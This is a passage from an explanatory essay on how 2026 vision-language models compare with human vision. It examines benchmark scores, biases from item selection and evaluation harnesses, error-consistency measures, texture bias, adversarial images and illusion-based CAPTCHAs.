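The ActiveVision results are for models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Later that month, Rasheed and colleagues published results for Astra and five other general models on 55 existing benchmarks, which they grouped into 34 abilities. Five of these bear directly on how machine vision compares with ours:

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
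|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Fine discrimination | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |

Astra matched human scores at reading text and at two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The human scores come from earlier reports on each benchmark, which tested different people under different conditions, so a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points means nothing. Still, a single system matched human scores on two fairly broad kinds of task, which no specialised CAPTCHA solver did. All six models scored above 93 at reading text, but only Astra reached the human level in spatial reasoning.

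In the other three rows, Astra looks worse relative to people if we count mistakes instead of successes. It made nearly three times as many mistakes as people at counting (17.3% against 6.0%), about four times as many at fine discrimination, and about 21 times as many at recognition.

The recognition result is strange because general models had passed CAPTCHAs most reliably when the task was to recognize something. The way Rasheed and colleagues chose their benchmarks probably explains it. They gave priority to difficult ones on which current models could still improve, so a benchmark of everyday objects that had become too easy was less likely to be included. This is a mild form of item selection, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Astra's score of 77.0 therefore doesn't mean that it would fail to recognize a quarter of everyday objects.

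Astra also did far better than people on some tasks, such as mathematics problems with diagrams (92.5 against 78.7). These tasks don't count toward breadth because people don't find them easy.

Tools helped here too. Astra counted better when it could point to each object and then count the points. Rasheed and colleagues found that using tools generally added no more than about 20% to the cost.

### Two scores for counting

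Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *HumanSightBench*, a ByteDance project, to collect questions that people find easy and models find hard. Annotators wrote questions about pictures from the web. Three other adults then answered each question separately, with a limit of 60 seconds and the ability to zoom in. A question normally stayed in only if all three got it right. The team also dropped questions that could be answered without the picture, and then those that models found too easy, which left 2,876.

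Su and colleagues tested eight models and counted a question as solved if at least one of three tries was right (pass@3). The best model, Astra, solved only 65.6% of the questions. It solved 36 of the 131 counting questions (27.5%), and no other model solved more.

In September, Astra scored about 11 points below people at counting, and in November it failed nearly three-quarters of a set of counting questions that people had answered correctly. Both figures can be right because the tests differed in how researchers picked the questions and scored the answers, and probably in what the pictures contained.

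Item selection alone could account for a difference of this size. Suppose a model solves a share a of some large pool of questions. The people building a test keep every question that it fails, and a share r of those that it solves. Its score on the finished test will be

a × r / (a × r + 1 − a).

A model that counts correctly in 82.7% of pictures (a = 0.827) would score about 28% if the builders threw out 92% of the questions it had solved (r = 0.08). We can't tell how close this is to what happened, because Su and colleagues don't state which models they used for the screening, how easy a question had to be before they removed it, or how many they removed. If they didn't screen with Astra, the effect on its score was probably smaller, since Astra solves some questions that other models fail.

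The selection also affected the human results. If each reviewer counts correctly 94% of the time, the human figure from Rasheed and colleagues, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on about 83% of the questions (0.94³). The rest would go back for another review, even if nothing was wrong with them. Because of this selection, these reviewers have a nearly perfect record on the questions that got through, but a fourth person would probably make the usual number of mistakes. Su and colleagues don't report a human average, and reading Astra's result as "27.5% against 100%" would be a mistake.

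The scoring, on the other hand, favors Astra, because a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. Astra solved 36 questions, or 27.5%, this way. Its average on a single try must lie between 9.2%, if it was right only once on each of those questions, and 27.5%, if it was right every time.

The pictures may matter as much as the selection. An answer that is off by one is wrong, so every extra object is another chance to fail. A model that overlooks each object with a probability of 2% and makes no other mistakes will count n objects correctly with a probability of 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten objects and 27% for 64. The 2% is an invented figure, but at that rate the same ability would produce both of Astra's scores.

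Some of the pictures in HumanSightBench are crowded. One question asks how many rings have exactly the same color as a marked one, and the answer is 106. Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. To answer correctly within the 60-second limit, a reviewer would have to count nearly two rings a second, unless the rings form rows or some other pattern that speeds up counting. Su and colleagues had a rule against questions that need extensive counting by hand, and this one seems to break it.

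The September figure is the better guide to how often Astra will miscount, at least in pictures like those in the benchmarks, and it comes with a human score for comparison. But Rasheed and colleagues don't say which benchmarks they used, so we can't describe those pictures exactly. The November figure shows that there are 95 counting questions that people answered correctly and Astra got wrong three times in a row. It can't serve as an error rate, and Su and colleagues warn against using their scores to estimate everyday mistakes. The 95 questions would be useful to someone designing a CAPTCHA, or to a developer checking whether the next model has improved. A shop that wants software to count its stock should test it on photographs of its own shelves.

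### How much of the gap the tests create

Reading, like counting, has two very different scores. Astra reads text as well as people do in the September comparison, but it solved only 58.0% of the reading questions in HumanSightBench. One question shows a comic-book speech bubble with the letters "cirto". Astra and three other models each read it three times, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". The models gave the word that would make sense in the bubble instead of the letters printed there. Real signs and documents seldom contain such traps, so a model can misread them every time and still read nearly everything correctly. A test that keeps the questions models fail will contain many of these traps.

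Someone could also do the opposite and build a test from tasks that people fail, such as reading letters with heavy local warp. Microsoft's network could read these in 2005, and people mostly couldn't. Such a test wouldn't show that people are nearly blind. HumanSightBench is one-sided in the same way. That is acceptable for testing breadth, but its overall score can't show whether people or machines see better.

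The viewing conditions also differed, since the reviewers could zoom in on the original picture while some of the models received a resized copy. This difference might have lowered those models' scores by many points, because Kimi K3's score on BabyVision rose a lot when it inspected the pictures in a different way.

Even so, test construction is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chen's and Zhang's teams describe in some detail how they built their benchmarks, and neither mentions removing questions because models could solve them. In both cases, people answered the same questions as the models and got about 95% right. The models' mistakes in ActiveVision also had a pattern that selection alone wouldn't produce, such as losing a line at its first step. Astra made nearly three times as many counting mistakes as people on benchmarks that other researchers had built for their own purposes.

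We can therefore be fairly confident that the best models of 2026 were worse than people at counting and at some kinds of close comparison, but much less confident about how much worse. To measure the gap, researchers would have to sample pictures at random from an ordinary source and keep them all, including the easy ones. They would also have to let people and models inspect the pictures in the same way, and report results separately for pictures with few objects and pictures with many.

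The gap in tracing seems to be closing faster than the gap in counting. Astra solved 84% of the 25 line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 28%. On counting, Astra scored 27.5% and Sol 10.7%. But if Su and colleagues screened the questions with Sol or a similar model, they removed many that Sol could solve, which partly explains its low scores.

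## New visual puzzles that cannot be practised

A developer who wants a model to count better can generate a million pictures of scattered dots and train on them, and can do much the same with tangled ropes, folded cubes or photographs of bridges. A high score on a published visual task may therefore show only that somebody trained the model on similar examples. Some benchmarks try to prevent this by giving each puzzle its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples or by experiment. Practice on other puzzles should then help much less than it does with a CAPTCHA.

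The best-known benchmarks of this kind are the ARC-AGI series. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. Models have since reached very high scores on both. But they usually receive these puzzles as rows of numbers, so the scores may have little to do with vision.

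### Rules from a few examples

Each task in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) shows pairs of grids, one before and one after some change. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid. Each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colors.

A made-up task shows how this works. The first example has three gray shapes, with one, two and three holes. A strip along the top of the grid contains one red cell, then two blue cells, then three yellow cells. In the "after" grid, the shape with one hole has turned red, the shape with two has turned blue and the shape with three has turned yellow. The second example has different shapes, and its strip contains one green cell and two orange ones. The shape with two holes turns orange, so the number of holes doesn't determine the color by itself. The rule that fits both examples is that each shape takes the color that has as many cells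 in the strip as the shape has holes. The test grid has a strip with new colors, and the solver has to redraw the whole grid using the same rule.

The real tasks need only what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one thing can be inside another. The Foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that more than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, to make sure that every task was solvable. The tasks are "easy" in that they need no training, but people took about five minutes per task on average.

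In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% of the tasks. The winner of that year's open competition reached 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by December, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and a Poetiq system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions solved 54% at $30 per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% the same month, and OpenAI's own table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%.

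The Foundation doubts that these gains came only from better reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of plain integers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colors, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors that ARC tasks assign to those numbers. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

That doesn't mean the model had seen the private tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how training can help without them. A developer can have a model invent new ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, a "new" puzzle will usually be close to one the model has practised. Puzzles made under the same rules form a challenge distribution, much as distorted words did in text CAPTCHAs, and a model can learn it even if no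 task repeats.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with 135 small games, which the Foundation calls environments. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the controls or the goal. The first level is easy enough that a player can sometimes pass it by accident, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

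One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only colored cells and has to press keys to find out which of them move and where the walls are. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it when it could write and run code. Astra began with movement and wrote a program to find routes through the maze. Then it wrote one for the combat rules and another to model the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen, to catch rules it had wrong.

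The designers took several steps to make practice less useful. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would suggest that the games were too similar. They published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private ones different from the public ones.

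The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this describes people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation could include it if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more finishers. An individual player would often fail, and the scoring also penalizes slow play. If a typical good player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

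(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* first reported 0.25% for it and 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Foundation changed the scoring in April. Scores this low mean that the models finished few levels. The squared penalty for extra actions can't explain them, because the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level would still get about 4% or more. Finishing only the first level of every five-level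 game at a human pace would give 6.7%.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Two scores on one day

The Foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each move, the model keeps only what it wrote in its reply and loses its private reasoning, where it may have worked out what a button does. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it gets too long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

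OpenAI had already complained about this in July, when Bigio and Sanders reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two features turned on. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 screens, in games that can take hundreds of moves.

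The two harnesses also gave very different results when Astra had less time to reason:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, Astra may have put its thinking into the reply, which it could reread on the next move. If so, most of the difference between the two columns comes from memory.

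Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, because Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% also come from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

The 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. A person who discovers on the third move that a red block opens a door still remembers it on the fourth, and the human players did not have to rely on written notes alone. Firestone's argument for equal conditions applies here. Chollet took a similar view of OpenAI's July result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to software designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

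Harnesses designed around particular games may not help with others. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that made models write each game's rules as a program. The Foundation did not verify that result, and the public games are easier, so it is weak evidence of how models would do on unfamiliar games. Astra's 99.9%, by contrast, comes from 55 private games.

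With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Even the Standard score may be better than an average person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because someone who finished every level with 40% more actions than the baseline player would score only 51%.

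### Numbers in place of pictures

Human players see a colored screen. According to OpenAI, models get only "a text representation of each frame" and the current level. Zeng and colleagues describe this representation as a 64×64 grid of color indices, or 4,096 numbers. The Gemini example suggests that models also receive ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as text.

Presenting a puzzle as a grid of numbers removes much of what makes vision difficult. The numbers have no shadows, blur or perspective, and an object's position is exact. In the Bern study, Grok could describe the open ring correctly and still miss it by about 100 pixels. If the image were a grid of numbers, the same model could find the ring's row and column by counting. Astra's notes for ARC-AGI-3 contain entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which record the player's position, what they are carrying and their direction. Astra didn't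 have to estimate any coordinates from a picture.

Some of the work still resembles seeing. The model has to decide which cells belong together, which group has moved and which is part of the background, and people do this by eye. But someone could, in principle, do it with their eyes shut while a friend read out the numbers. This fits the designers' aim, which was for the difficulty to lie in "reasoning, rather than perception". They took the Duke result as evidence that reading the screen wasn't what held models back. That is a reasonable conclusion about screens given as text, but the result doesn't show how models would do with images.

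A direct test would give a model the same private games twice, once as numbers and once as images. If Astra scored 99% both ways, that would be evidence about vision, at least for simple colored shapes. If it scored much lower with images, the difference would measure how much the text had helped. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a long game, from images alone. But the game is decades old and has many guides, so this result can't replace the experiment.

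Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it can discover rules it wasn't told, which no CAPTCHA solver needed to do, but weak evidence that it can find those rules by looking.

### Questions about what a picture implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-finding and everyday judgment on real photographs and videos. One picture shows two parked cars, and the question is whether another car could fit between them. One video shows someone running after a bus, and the question is why they stop. In another picture, an object hides the label on a beaker, but the labels on the neighboring beakers increase by equal steps, so the viewer can work out the hidden one.

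People wrote 3,466 questions, and each had to pass three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions that needed special knowledge or had no agreed answer. They also rejected any that a sharp close-up would answer immediately, because the aim was to test what people infer from a scene, not how well they make out its details. Only 522 questions passed, 288 about images and 234 about videos. Models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against a list of required points. Two other models gave the same verdict on over 95% of a sample.

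GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models, with 53.6% on a single try. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%, and most of the others scored below 40%. Twenty people answered the questions in the same way and scored 93.1%. When Astra answered without the picture or video, its score fell to 6.6%, so these questions depend on visual input in a way that ARC-AGI-3 does not.

The human score is probably somewhat inflated, because the reviewers removed questions on which people disagreed. But the described procedure did not remove questions because models could answer them, so Astra's score doesn't have the bias that made its counting score on HumanSightBench so low. Some models were at a disadvantage on videos because they received still frames at a rate of two per second or less, but this doesn't account for the gap, since on images alone Astra scored 55.6% and people scored 94.1%.

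Guo and colleagues then classified 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failure to infer something that the scene doesn't show, and 5% to faulty reasoning from the right facts. Perception errors included misjudging who or what something is (20%), which way it faces (12%) and whether it is the right size to fit (12%).

The line between perception and inference is not very clear. Guo and colleagues counted missing a decisive visual cue, the largest cause of errors (21%), as a failure of inference. If the cue was visible and the model overlooked it, we could equally call that a failure to see, and perception would then account for about three-quarters of the errors. Under either classification, the models rarely failed because they reasoned badly from a correct description of the scene. This fits Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3, where the text supplies such a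 description.

Among the 27 questions about whether someone or something could reach a place, Astra at its highest setting got about 6 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got about 16. Astra had matched people on tests of two-dimensional spatial reasoning in the September comparison, so its trouble may be with depth. The effect of tools supports this. Guo and colleagues gave models software for inspecting the pictures and videos on 388 of the questions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best system, Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. Across the systems tested, the tools reduced most kinds of mistake, such as missed cues, from 154 to 110, but mistakes about depth, where a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101. Zooming in on a picture can reveal a small object but not how far away it is.

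### General ability or practice

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have risen rapidly because models have become much better at learning new things, or because developers started training on similar games once the format was public. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to prompt a serious argument about the cause.

The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was known and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no proof that it did. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on those puzzles than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought training on one genre would produce this pattern.

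Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game proves little. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing far worse overall. Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, and Ning later agreed that the gain was real, though much smaller.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* offers another comparison. Its questions were new, so developers can't have trained earlier models on them, though some of the pictures may have been in the training data.

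| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 53.6% |

Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but the two were level on the new questions, so a big lead on ARC-AGI-3 does not necessarily carry over to judging real scenes. This doesn't prove special training, because some of Sol's deficit on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness and the two benchmarks test different things. Astra led on both benchmarks, scoring about 24 points above Sol on the new questions. Nobody could have practised those questions, so that lead is hard to explain without some general improvement.

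Practising a genre of game before being tested on new examples is fair. The human players had presumably played video games before, and knew to try the keys and watch what moved. Astra couldn't have finished 55 private games efficiently by remembering answers, since each had its own rules. Whatever its training contained, it learned a method that works on new games of this type, which we would call transfer if a person did it.

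It is unclear how far the method reaches, and early results on ARC-AGI-3 give some reason for caution. In December 2025, a system that used Gemini 3 Pro solved over half of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Three months later, the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. The loss of memory between moves explains part of the low score, but people who can solve the ARC-AGI-2 grids can usually get past at least the first level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize says that Astra's results are not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is already considering what its next benchmark should test.

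## Whether machines make the same mistakes as people

A person and a program can score equally while making different mistakes, as with the hypothetical solver that relied on water to identify bridges. The items both get right don't distinguish them, because any method that works gives the same answers. Mistakes are more informative, as with the models that undercounted the objects in crowded pictures. Comparing a system's mistakes with people's is the most direct way to find out whether it sees as they do, short of looking inside it.

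### How to compare mistakes

Two observers will miss some of the same items by luck. To allow for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured error consistency with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that psychologists already used to compare raters. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

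c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If they actually agree on a share c_obs, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 if a machine and a person share as many mistakes as chance would produce, negative if they share fewer, and 1 if they miss exactly the same items.

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items by chance (0.81 + 0.01). If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. In a set of 1,000 pictures, each gets 100 wrong. They would share 10 of those mistakes by chance, and here they share 20, but κ is still low because they could have shared all 100.

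A high κ doesn't prove that two systems work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that go through different steps but always return the same list. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

A low κ can mislead too. People don't fully agree with each other, partly because some of their mistakes are careless, so a machine's κ should be compared with the κ between two people, not with 1. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also points out that κ approaches 0 as a machine's accuracy approaches 100%. If a person gets 90% right and a machine 98%, κ can't exceed about 0.31, even if the person also missed everything the machine missed. For a network that gets 99.8% right, as Google's did on reCAPTCHA text, the limit would be about 0.04. Researchers therefore compare mistakes on pictures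 that are hard for both people and machines.

The choice of pictures can also determine whether people or machines appear to have an odd weakness. In the experiments on cropped photographs, people's accuracy dropped suddenly on crops chosen using human responses. But Funke and colleagues describe an experiment that chose crops using a machine's failures, and people's accuracy fell only slightly.

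### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known difference in how people and networks recognize objects. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so to test which matters more, the researchers used software to give a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People mostly go by the outline in such pictures. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next guesses were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

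The network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, where a patch of skin or fur is presumably often enough to identify the object. The researchers then trained the same design on a repainted version of ImageNet, in which texture no longer helped, and it learned to use shape. So the bias toward texture came from the training images, not from a fixed limit of the network's design.

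In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare sixteen networks with people. Ten people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. On the pictures where texture and shape conflicted, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. The team also tested CORnet-S, a network that other researchers had called the best current model of the primate visual system. Its average κ with people was 0.066, slightly below that of AlexNet, a network from 2012 (0.080).

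The networks did share mistakes with one another. The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, more than twice the κ between two people. Networks that were better at labeling ordinary photographs made mistakes more like people's on black silhouettes, but not on the conflicting pictures or line drawings. Silhouettes later became the test on which machines came closest to people.

Geirhos and several colleagues reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that the best models had caught up with people in accuracy on many kinds of distorted pictures but still made different mistakes. Training on far larger sets of pictures often brought the models' mistakes closer to people's.

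A solver that relies on texture could pass a CAPTCHA made of street photographs but fail one that shows the same objects as pencil drawings. The general models of 2026 don't seem to rely on texture so heavily. In the Bern study, Gemini 3.1 Pro found every insect, including those in pixel art and stylized drawings, which have no insect texture.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Models trained on pictures from across the web still made mistakes fairly unlike people's in 2025. *LAION-C* (2025) tested them on images unlike those in their training data and found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared which questions models and people got wrong on six tests of chart reading. It also split the human answers into random halves to measure how well one group's errors predicted the other's. On every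 test, every model predicted human errors far less well than another group of people did.

In the most detailed recent comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes from 2018 and compared the models' answers with those of the ten people who had seen them then. A silhouette has no texture or interior detail, so an observer has to recognize the object by its outline. The average κ between pairs of people was 0.489. The table shows five of the models, including CLIP and SigLIP, older models that learned to match pictures with captions.

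| Observer | Silhouettes right | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 72% | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 84% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models got more silhouettes right than people did, but only four of those agreed with people as closely, measured by κ, as people agreed with each other on average: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5. The κ between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Opus 4.6's κ was above the human average and about the same as that of the most typical person, who had a κ of 0.62 with the other nine.

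GPT-5.4-Pro was the most accurate model and still matched the human κ, so high accuracy didn't force κ down here. Newer models also didn't become steadily more human. Opus 4.7 got slightly more silhouettes right than its predecessor, but its κ was much lower. The paper's title goes too far, though, because across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to have a somewhat higher κ.

The claim that most models beat people at this task also needs a caveat, because people saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second and the models had no such limit. The test used only 80 pictures, so the human score lies within the margin of error for more than half of the 34 models. Neither problem affects the main finding that models with similar accuracy differed widely in how closely their mistakes matched people's.

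Athreya and Malladi also tested whether models group things as people do. In one task, the observer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. When researchers repeat the test, people's most common choice stays the same about 86% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, made that choice 56% of the time. Opus 4.6, whose mistakes on silhouettes closely resembled people's, made it only 40% of the time, and always naming the first object would have matched people 39% of the time. Evidently, a model can share people's mistakes on one task without seeing as they do in general.

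A training experiment led to the same conclusion. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) describes a small vision-language model trained on the correct answers to questions about cause and effect in pyramids of blocks. The model's agreement with people (κ) reached 0.42 on those questions, but was −0.03 and 0.01 on two related tasks with towers of blocks. A developer could therefore train a model to err like people on a published test without making it more like them on other tasks.

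Whether people or models do better can depend on the task, even within one subject, as *AppCon-Bench* (2026) found for the appearance of materials. People did better than every model at matching a material to a reference when the object's shape or the lighting changed, but most of the larger models did as well as people or better when there was no reference picture. Larger models also tended to agree with people more, although size does not guarantee agreement, as the two versions of Claude Opus show.

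### Altered pictures and illusions

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel it. A program calculates which small changes to the pixels would most raise the network's confidence in a wrong label. The result may look like an ordinary vase to a person, while the network labels it a cat with near-total confidence.

People are slightly sensitive to the same image changes that fool networks. Elsayed's team had fooled people with altered pictures shown only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, let people look for as long as they liked. Each person saw two altered copies of one picture and had to say which looked more like a cat, for example. One copy contained changes that pushed a network toward "cat". People chose that copy more often than chance,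 even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale of 256. The changes shifted people's choices slightly in the same direction as the network's, but they could change the network's answer completely.

With illusions, people are the ones who make the mistake. Two gray squares may be identical but look different because of their backgrounds. A program that reads the pixel values will correctly report that they match, which shows that it doesn't see them as we do. A vision-language model that gives the human answer might share the illusion, or it might have learned the answer from text about it. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this with pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick, such as circles that really do differ in size. Many models of the time still treated them as illusions, apparently because they recognized the type of picture and repeated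 what people usually write about it. HallusionBench, an earlier test mentioned in *Failing to See or Failing to Know* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), covers failures in which a visual illusion and reasoning from language interact in this way.

In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed using illusions to tell people from programs. Their IllusionCAPTCHA blends a hidden picture into an unrelated scene, and the visitor must choose the right description from a list. Some of the wrong choices are designed to attract language models. The team reported that about 87% of people passed on the first try and that none of the models they tested ever passed.

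The visitor who sees the hidden picture isn't making a mistake, so this CAPTCHA, like other visual CAPTCHAs, tests an ability that people had and those models lacked. Some of the models' failures may have come from the wording of the choices rather than from their vision. A program generates the pictures, so a developer could make many more and train a model on them.

A CAPTCHA based on a true illusion would have to accept the wrong answer and reject a visitor who correctly said that the gray squares match. This would be closer to Turing's game, in which a machine can be identified because it is too accurate. But a programmer who knew the rule could make a program give the human answer. The designers would need illusions whose effect on people is hard to predict without human vision, and they might then be unable to grade the answers automatically.

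### Where the mistakes arise

A wrong answer about a picture isn't always a mistake in seeing it. In the Bern study, some models described the open ring but missed its position, so they had seen at least part of what they needed. Three studies from 2026 tried to find the stage at which models go wrong.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared how well people and nine models from 2017 to 2025 described 200 pictures, half of them film stills of complicated social scenes. Twenty people described each picture, 50 others voted for the best descriptions, and software measured how close in meaning the remaining descriptions were to the winner. One still shows a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse gives him an injection. The 2017 model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A 2024 model described the injection and the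 boy's reaction. Descriptions from the five most recent models did about as well as the best human ones, and did so again on 100 pictures that nobody had put online.

Murlidaran and Eckstein then looked for five kinds of error. The newest models rarely made the first four, which were missing an important object, misnaming it, recognizing it but leaving it out, and inventing one that wasn't there. The fifth was relying on a different part of the picture from people. To detect it, the researchers covered about a third of a picture at a time and collected new descriptions. If people's descriptions suffered most when the left side was hidden, and the model's when the right side was, they had relied on different parts. The newest models still made this error, but each comparison used only three covered versions of a picture, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

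Relying on a different part of the picture seemed to do the least harm. Descriptions with no errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the best human one. The average was 0.56 where the model had relied on different parts, and about 0.4 where it had missed, misnamed or invented an object. These averages combine old and new models, so they don't show how much these errors affect a current model's descriptions. One-sentence descriptions are also an easy test, because a model can describe what is happening in a crowd without being able to count the people in it.

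Vo and colleagues separated failures to recognize a subject from gaps in knowledge about it. They gave four small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) a picture and a question whose answer wasn't visible, such as where an insect is native. They counted the subject as recognized only if the model answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If a model had recognized the subject but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name included.

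| Result | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
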